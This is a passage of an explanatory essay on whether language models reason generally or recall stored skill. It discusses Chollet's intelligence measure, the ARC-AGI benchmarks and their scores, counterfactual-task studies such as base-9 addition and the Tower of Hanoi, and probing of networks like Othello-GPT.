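Here θ is the required skill, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. A curriculum C is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback the system goes through while learning, and prob(C) is the probability of that sequence. A system that often fails to reach the required skill gets a lower score.

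The other three terms are amounts of information divided by the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. P, the priors, is the fraction of that program that the system in effect has before it starts learning. E, the experience, is the relevant new information it receives while learning. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of the program that the system would still lack if it had its starting knowledge and the simplest solution that gets every training example right. If that solution also works on the test, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

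Suppose two systems are certain to reach the same skill on a task where ω and θ are both 1. The first has P = 0.1, E = 0.4 and GD = 0.5, so the task contributes 0.5/0.5, or 1. The second starts with much more of the solution, with P = 0.6, E = 0.4 and GD = 0.2, so the task contributes 0.2/1.0, or 0.2. By this formula, the second system is a fifth as intelligent as the first, although both reach the same skill.

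Nobody can calculate these terms exactly, because they depend on the shortest possible programs. They also depend on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's formula does, and this could matter a lot for tasks with short solutions. Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. He wants to test machines on tasks that matter to people, and he argues that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb at finding the longest. His choice of scope is openly subjective, so his measure can't rank all possible agents.

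### What one ARC puzzle tests

Chollet published 1,000 puzzles with the paper, as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three examples of an input grid and the matching output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with every cell correct. In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue object until they touch. This is a one-row version, with dots for empty cells:

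| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R . . B . | . . R B . |
| Example 2 | . B . . R | . B R . . |
| Test | R . . . B | ? |

The answer is ". . . R B". But the rule "move red two cells towards blue" also fits both examples and gives ". . R . B". People are likely to choose the first rule because they expect a moving object to continue until something stops it. A system without that expectation, or something like it, has no reason to choose correctly.

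The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what psychologists call core knowledge, a set of expectations about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that people seem to be born with. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols. Chollet kept 200 of them private because he wanted them to be new to the developers as well as to their systems. ARC measures some parts of his formula but only holds fixed or assumes others.

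| Part of the formula | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Puzzles on small grids | Turn-based games on a grid |
| Skill | Measured, as the share of puzzles solved | Measured, as levels completed |
| Experience | Held fixed at a few examples | Measured, as actions taken in the game |
| Priors | Assumed to be core knowledge | Assumed to be core knowledge |
| Generalisation difficulty | Not quantified | Not quantified |

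An ARC-AGI-1 score therefore measures skill after very little practice. It reflects intelligence in Chollet's sense only if the systems being compared start with similar priors, and he wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors. He also acknowledged that no study had established whether ARC scores predict success at anything else.

### How AI systems beat the first two versions

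In 2020 the best entry in a public competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, improving only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to an announcement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). Developers had increased data and computing power enormously over those four years, so this small gain is among the better evidence against the simplest form of the prediction-at-scale hypothesis.

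Two methods then raised the scores quickly. The first was test-time training, in which a system briefly adjusts its weights on a puzzle's own examples before answering. Systems using it reached 53.5% in 2024. The second was reasoning at length before answering. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. Chollet's original rules for the test allow this because each private puzzle has its own underlying rule.

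o3 cost about $4,500 a puzzle, according to Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 96% for about $7. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the fall in cost to running fewer attempts in parallel. For comparison, an average online worker solves about 77% of the public evaluation puzzles.

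ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules that have several steps or depend on context. People needed about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds. Panels of people solved every puzzle, but the average person solved 60%. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 later reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. A system from the company Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro write programs and repeatedly improve them, reached 54% at $30 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% by February 2026, and the best score was above 90% by July.

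Cheap systems did much worse. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, and needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles for training. Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of system scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits on systems' ability to combine rules. The later scores make that interpretation hard to defend, unless developers got past the limits by training for the test.

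The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, believes that this happened to some extent. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how it could happen. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle is still new to the model but closely resembles puzzles it has practised.

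The foundation's evidence is a transcript in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model's training data must have included ARC data. However, the model could have learned the codes from ordinary web pages about ARC, so the transcript doesn't show that Google trained it on millions of puzzles, or how much its score depended on such training.

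### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

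The designers tried to make every game new. They treated two games as too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also aimed to reject levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They published 25 games and kept 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models and 55 fully private for competitions. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

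Ten members of the public tried each game without practice, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve all of them.

The score depends on the number of actions. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the middle person as the baseline (the slower of the middle two if the number is even). Then

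level score = (baseline actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. A system that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. At 100 actions, five times the baseline, the score would be 4%, and the testers stop the run. Only moves in the game and restarts of a level count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the last counts for 5/15 of the score and the first for 1/15, so a system that completes only the first three can't score more than 40%.

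*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency as the same as learning efficiency. The two are related, but the number of actions a player takes depends on planning as well as learning, because a player who understands a level perfectly can still take a long route through it. The count also excludes everything that happened before the game began.

Squaring the efficiency ratio gives ordinary human play a low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level would get that score by taking about 1.44 times as many actions as the baseline. A score of 100% is therefore well above a typical person's, and a system that scores 25% may be half as efficient as the baseline.

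The scoring rule has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a stricter rule at launch, which compared systems to the second-best of the ten people and gave no credit for beating that person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in the launch figures and 0.50% in the foundation's revised paper in April. None of the four leading models reached 1% in either set of results.

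### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The scores then rose quickly. In the table, a harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | ARC Prize's own | Semi-private | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own | Semi-private | 7.8% |
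| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with two settings changed | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's own | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

In July 2026 OpenAI explained why its models had done so badly. Its models write private reasoning before each move, and ARC Prize's harness deleted it afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long record instead of losing the oldest part. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

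About five weeks later, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra tested both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best Standard run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. Among the Standard runs, more reasoning before each move made the whole test cheaper, because Astra finished in fewer moves.

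ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This figure can't describe the Standard runs if it includes levels that Astra failed to finish, because a system that beat the median person on nearly every level would score far more than 62.7%. In the transcripts, Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own symbolic shorthand and used them to track the state and plan its moves. It did this in games it had never seen, which is hard to explain by stored facts about particular games.

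The harness doesn't account for all of Astra's large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC Prize's own harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7%. When the models kept their reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones, which are harder.

### Whether the harness belongs to the system

The foundation had originally wanted no harness in its official results. It argued that a truly general system would not need outside help designed for the task, and it had good evidence that scores obtained with such help can be misleading. Researchers built a harness around three of the public games, and on a variant of another game it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On a different game, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained strategies its builders had worked out, and these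 didn't carry over to that game.

Preserving a model's reasoning is different because it gives the model only what it has already worked out for itself, with no added information about the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and few people would judge that person's intelligence by the result. The adapter also worked across 55 games that OpenAI had not seen, which is the test the hand-built harness failed.

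Chollet accepts this if the settings are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder reports. He still thinks models may not be compared on equal terms when providers use different settings, but he considers this acceptable if they report the settings and costs. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, calls the adapter OpenAI-specific, while TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both descriptions are accurate. The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies, and the adapter figure is closer to what a customer using Astra would get.

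TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", which complicates the explanation in terms of lost reasoning. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the record. The result also means that Astra could play these unfamiliar games with hardly any deliberation. Either efficient learning or a lot of earlier practice on similar games could explain this.

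Other companies have since claimed nearly perfect scores for Claude Opus 5 using their own harnesses. Strands Agents reports 99.95% with its harness. Such claims call for caution because outside developers can normally run only the 25 public games, and the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on those by replaying human moves.

### What success on the games shows

Before the scores rose, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. A prediction made in advance deserves more weight than an explanation made afterwards, but a high score could also have other causes.

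The most obvious other explanation for a high score is training for the format. The foundation warned in its paper that a developer could generate large numbers of similar games and train on them. Games suit this approach well because a program can create them and check exactly whether a player has won. According to the paper, reasoning models succeed wherever they have enough knowledge of a field and an exact way to check answers, and a developer could supply both for grid games. We can't tell from Astra's scores whether OpenAI did this. If it did, a high score was likely whether or not Astra learns well in general, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

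Even then, the simplest stored-skill explanation would fail, because the private games have different mechanics from the public ones and a player can't win by recalling a solution to another game. Astra must at least have procedures for exploring a game, working out its rules and planning. Testers could investigate how widely those procedures apply by changing one feature of the format at a time, such as hiding part of the grid or letting the game run in real time. A system with general procedures should lose little more efficiency than people do after each change.

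Another possibility is that Astra learns efficiently, but only in a narrow class of tasks. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model on tests of banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. If the games measured an ability that improves performance on all tasks, such a large gain should have raised the index score too. This is only weak evidence, because Artificial Analysis soon rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and the two models may compare differently on the new version.

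### Whether pretraining counts as experience

Neither Astra nor a person playing one of the games for the first time has practised it, but Astra has already trained on an enormous amount of data. Whether this data counts as experience depends on what we define as the system. If the system is an untrained network together with a training procedure, all the training data is experience. If it is the finished model, the same information is part of its priors. Chollet's formula penalises both priors (P) and experience (E), because both are in the denominator, but only to the extent that the information is relevant to the task.

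ARC-AGI-3 penalises neither. It counts the actions taken during the game and assumes that every player starts with only core knowledge. This isn't true of any language model, or quite true of the human testers, since adults have decades of experience, often including video games. The scores therefore compare how much new experience two very differently prepared players need. This is useful to know about a finished system, but it doesn't establish that Astra is more intelligent than people by Chollet's 2019 definition.

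Systems that start with almost no training come closer to what his formula describes. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues describe two other systems, one with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and one with 76,000 that scored between 20% and 34%. These results show that a system can learn many ARC rules without any general pretraining. The average online worker scored 77%, but had a lifetime of seeing objects move and collide, so the gap can't show that people learn more efficiently from nothing.

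### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", although OpenAI's launch encouraged that conclusion. Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Short games with a few keys, a fully visible grid and no language cover a very small part of that. A general learner ought to play them almost perfectly, but doing so isn't enough to show that a system is a general learner.

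The foundation says that its tests measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, and that it has to make new versions as the gap moves. Critics could object that a test which counts against AGI when models fail, but never for it when they succeed, can't prove sceptics wrong. The asymmetry is reasonable for a single test, because one failure at an easy learning task can refute a claim of full generality, but one success can't prove it. It would be unreasonable for the whole series. If designers search hard for tasks that people learn easily and AI systems don't, and can no longer find any, the foundation must, by its own definition, count that as strong evidence for AGI. In September 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was still the newest test in the series.

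## Experiments that alter familiar problems

ARC's designers try to invent tasks that no system has been trained on. An easier way to test for stored skill is to take a problem that a model already solves and change something that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands it. Researchers can replace the names and numbers in a word problem, or change a convention such as the base of the number system, while keeping the steps of the solution the same. A model that uses a general procedure should lose little accuracy, while the stored-skill hypothesis predicts a large drop.

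The familiar version of the problem serves as a control. If a model answers it correctly but fails the altered version, the failure can't come from a general inability to read the question or do that kind of problem. It may still have happened because the altered version is harder or because the model misunderstood the change.

### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made such changes to 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* and called the altered versions counterfactual tasks. One example is the sum 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column that adds up to nine becomes 0 and carries 1. This happens in the right-hand column, where 7 + 2 makes nine, and again in the next column, where 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine. The second carry gives the leading 1 in 100.

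Anyone who understands carrying can do this by carrying at nine instead of ten. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check that it had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it which number comes next in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time. Misunderstanding therefore explains only a small part of the gap. These are some of GPT-4's other results:

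| Task | What changed | Familiar | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a program's result | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Directions turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% |
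| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100% | 61% |
| Recalling notes from famous melodies | A different key | 64% | 45% |

The chess score is close to the 50% that guessing would give, but GPT-4 did better than chance on most tasks. Models that did better on a familiar task also tended to do better on its altered version. Wu and colleagues concluded that models both reason and recite, to degrees that vary by task.

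The differences between bases are more informative than the average drop. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, but 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these appear more often in text than bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Carrying is no easier in base 8 than in base 9, so a model that applied a general procedure should do about equally well in both. A model that relied on stored skill would do better in the bases that appear more often in text, as GPT-4 did.

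A single worked example, however, raised GPT-4's score on base-8 addition from 60% to 97%. One example could hardly teach base-8 addition to a system that had no procedure for it, so GPT-4 probably had one already but often failed to use it. With 16 examples, its base-9 score rose to 88%, still 11 or 12 points below its base-10 score.

### Common answers and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues traced effects of this kind to the training task. A language model learns to predict likely text, so they expected it to be more accurate when the right answer is common text, even if the task has nothing to do with frequency. They found this with the rot-13 cipher, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The models decoded common sentences more accurately than rare ones, although the same mechanical procedure works for both.

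Suppose a model's decoding favours the right word over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar word is 100 times as common. Combining the decoding with the word frequencies gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. People do something similar when they read bad handwriting, and it is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. But a reliable decoding procedure would leave almost no uncertainty for word frequency to resolve.

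Training models to reason weakened the effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 and found large improvements on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. o1 was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when tasks and answers were common.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which models had to judge the outcomes of real policy studies. A study's citation count made no detectable difference to accuracy. Models were right only 39% of the time on a case from a very widely cited experiment on fining parents who collect their children late from daycare. Errors were concentrated in cases where the result was counterintuitive. This counts against the idea that models recall studies they have read about, but it fits McCoy's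 account if the intuitive answer is also the one that text makes more likely.

Smaller models trained with reinforcement learning also do worse when a problem's premise contradicts what they know. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on such problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

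Apple researchers applied the method to school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants, which the researchers took as a sign that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

Later evidence has weakened that conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. It also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which the Apple team had denied. After accounting for this difference, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Some models did better when they could write a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests they had set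 the problem up correctly and then miscalculated. Learned patterns alone seemed to explain the results of only two models.

The other 12 models may also have had a drop that the re-analysis missed. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a real fall of 3 or 4 points could easily go undetected. On the other hand, the 25 models all answered the same 100 original questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the variants were slightly harder than those originals, every model would have done worse on them.

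The Apple team also added irrelevant clauses to the problems, a change that Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine. Suppose Maria buys 12 pencils on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, 3 of which are red, and the question is how many she bought in total. A model that subtracts the red ones answers 18 instead of 21. Adding one such clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). Pupils may make the same mistake, since school problems rarely include unnecessary numbers.

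The same 2026 work altered the 100 original problems in seven ways, each at increasing strength. Distracting text made performance collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the stronger models mostly handled changes of format and wording. Collapse under distraction was therefore not a general weakness of language models.

Other surface changes still affect performance. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that shuffling the clauses of a logic problem lowered reasoning models' scores, although the order makes no logical difference. When the researchers doubled a problem's length by repeating its 50 clauses under new names, it was about as hard for models as a problem with 100 different clauses, and they rarely detected the repetition.

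### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 several of the same Apple researchers published a more ambitious test, which changed the size of a puzzle and kept its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
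- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers swap sides along a line by sliding or jumping.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The reasoning models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As each puzzle grew, their accuracy fell gradually and then collapsed to about zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, the models also started to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method made almost no difference.

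Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would explain the failure as a gap in stored skill.

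#### The replies

Lawsen (2025) made three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. The most damaging was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles in a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

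Lawsen also argued that models were reaching their output limits. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen admits that the collapse came well before that. He suggested that models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long, and some outputs did include this explanation. But stopping early doesn't explain wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

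Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials. The result shows that a model can state a method it fails to carry out move by move. It is weak evidence that the model could have worked out the method itself, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the model could have recalled the program.

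#### Whether small slips explain the collapse

A system that understands a method perfectly will often fail at long puzzles if it makes occasional mistakes. If each move is independently right with probability p, a solution of n moves is right with probability pⁿ. About half of attempts succeed at 69 moves if p is 99%, and at 693 moves if p is 99.9%.

A constant error rate over more moves can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If we take that to mean 95% of its solutions were right, the same error rate per move would make about 66% right with eight disks and 18% with ten. But the solutions it tried in its reasoning were almost never right from eight disks onwards, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

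Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found one possible cause of failures on long tasks. They gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. Models became more likely to make mistakes once the text in front of them contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning before answering reduced the problem. Sinha and colleagues therefore attribute these failures to execution, not an inability to reason.

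#### What later tests confirmed

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two most disputed puzzles. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits probably don't explain the whole collapse. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

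The results were different for River Crossing, where Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs, which take about 200 crossings, when the boat held four. One pair can ferry all the others across, so a short plan is enough to produce the long solution. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the claim that models could manage only a handful of crossings doesn't hold for every solvable version.

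Some later models still struggled with longer tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), as embodied tasks got longer, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 7% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 4%. Neither was among the strongest models by then. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC's games, which also require long series of good moves, suggest that the newest models would get well past eight disks, though those games are different tasks.

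### Competence, performance and human controls

Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows how to do, from performance, what the person manages on a particular occasion. Someone who knows how to add can still make a mistake in a long column of figures. Much of the argument between Lawsen and Shojaee is about this distinction, because a correct program is evidence of competence, while a list of moves measures performance.

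Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse on altered tasks when short of time but have the competence to do them with enough time to think, though they didn't test this. If mistakes don't rule out competence in people, they don't rule it out in models either, so researchers have to give both the same altered tasks.

Letter-string puzzles ask, for example, what *ijk* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*. Researchers have altered these puzzles by shuffling the alphabet or replacing the letters with symbols. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), people did about equally well with every alphabet on the simplest puzzles, while GPT models did worse with the unfamiliar alphabets, especially the symbols. People's scores also fell substantially on some harder puzzles with symbols. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did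 badly with every alphabet.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offers a different explanation for the models' failures. People and GPT-4 both found puzzles harder when the rule skipped a letter, and people did better than GPT-4 overall. When GPT-4 could run code, which helped it count positions in the alphabet, it did as well as people. On this view, GPT-4 had trouble with counting rather than with seeing the analogy. Its mistakes also somewhat resembled people's, since 46% of them followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes. However, people didn't need code to do well, so GPT-4 still had a weakness when it worked without code.

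People are also less consistent than a simple contrast between reasoning and pattern matching implies. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in an everyday problem could make both people and models more or less accurate, even when the problem seemed to require the same understanding of the world. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, a small model, Gemma 4 12B, matched individual participants as well as participants matched one another. Sensitivity to wording therefore can't rule out general intelligence in models without also ruling it out in people.

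### What kind of drop would separate the hypotheses

GPT-4 lost 60 points when it moved from base 10 to base 9. That would be strong evidence of stored skill if people lost 5 points on the same sums, and hardly any if they lost 55. The useful quantity is the excess drop:

excess drop = (model's familiar score − model's altered score) − (people's familiar score − people's altered score)

An excess near zero doesn't distinguish stored skill from imperfect general reasoning. If a model's score falls to chance and the scores of people given enough time hardly fall at all, stored skill is the much better explanation, provided the model understood the change. For results between these two, the pattern of errors is more useful than the size of the drop. Comparing the model with people is fairest when both start from similar scores that are not close to 100%, because a perfect score doesn't show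 how much ability a test-taker has to spare.

| | Stored skill predicts | Imperfect general reasoning predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest versions | Those that are rare in text, even if simple | Those with more steps, even if common |
| Typical wrong answer | The answer to the familiar version, such as 89 | A slip that could occur in either version |
| Notes, code or more time | Little improvement | Most of the loss disappears |
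| An easier version of a famous puzzle | The score can fall | The score holds or rises |

An easier version of a familiar problem is an especially good test because added difficulty can't explain a failure. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) rewrote well-known puzzles so that the answers became trivial, as would happen in a river-crossing puzzle if the boat had room for everyone. Leading models of the time solved the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, with errors that suggested they had memorised the originals. This is good evidence that those models relied on stored skill. Testing people on the same puzzles would still help, because someone who recognises a famous riddle may also give the usual answer without noticing the change.

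### When a later model passes

Newer models often pass altered tests that older ones failed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models got only two of the modifications completely wrong when tested on altered stories about what a character believes. The scoring was generous, since a model could still earn the point by correcting itself when asked to explain its answer.

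Better general reasoning would produce such improvements, but so would training on the altered form, as with ARC's puzzles. A developer could train a model on the data Wu and colleagues published, or on millions of base-9 sums generated by a short program. A high score in base 9 therefore does little to show which explanation is correct.

Testers can avoid this problem by inventing alterations after a model is trained and choosing ones that people find no harder than the published ones. Suppose a model scores 95% in base 9. If it scores 40% in base 7, it has learned base 9 specifically. If it scores 95% in base 7 too, and again after the testers swap the meanings of two digits, it has a procedure for addition that doesn't depend on the base or the symbols. That would count against the stored-skill hypothesis for addition, even if the model acquired the procedure from millions of practice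 sums.

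## Evidence from inside trained models

A system's answers alone often can't show how it produced them, because a general procedure and a large enough collection of shortcuts may give the same answers. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four. The grid is seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high, players drop disks until it is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that chooses columns at random, with no record of the game, picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions, so anyone who judged it by its legal moves would conclude that it had nearly mastered the rules.

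Neural networks offer another source of evidence because researchers who have a copy of a network can record all the values inside it and change any of them while it runs.

### Reading a network and editing it

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. To find out whether the activations contain some fact, such as where the pieces are on a board, researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict the fact from the activations.

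A successful probe does not by itself show that a network learned the information during training or that it uses it. Even a network with random weights preserves much of its input in scrambled form, and a probe can recover some of it, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. To test whether a trained network uses the information, they edit its activations until the probe's output changes, run the rest of the network, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

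### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The games were made of random legal moves, and each was written as a sequence of squares. Nothing in the data described the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

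They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one more layer got 1.7% wrong at the best point in the network, or about one square per board. The second probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained one didn't come from the probe alone.

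A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes did work when researchers labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by its colour. A probe can therefore fail even when the network encodes a fact, because researchers described that fact in different terms.

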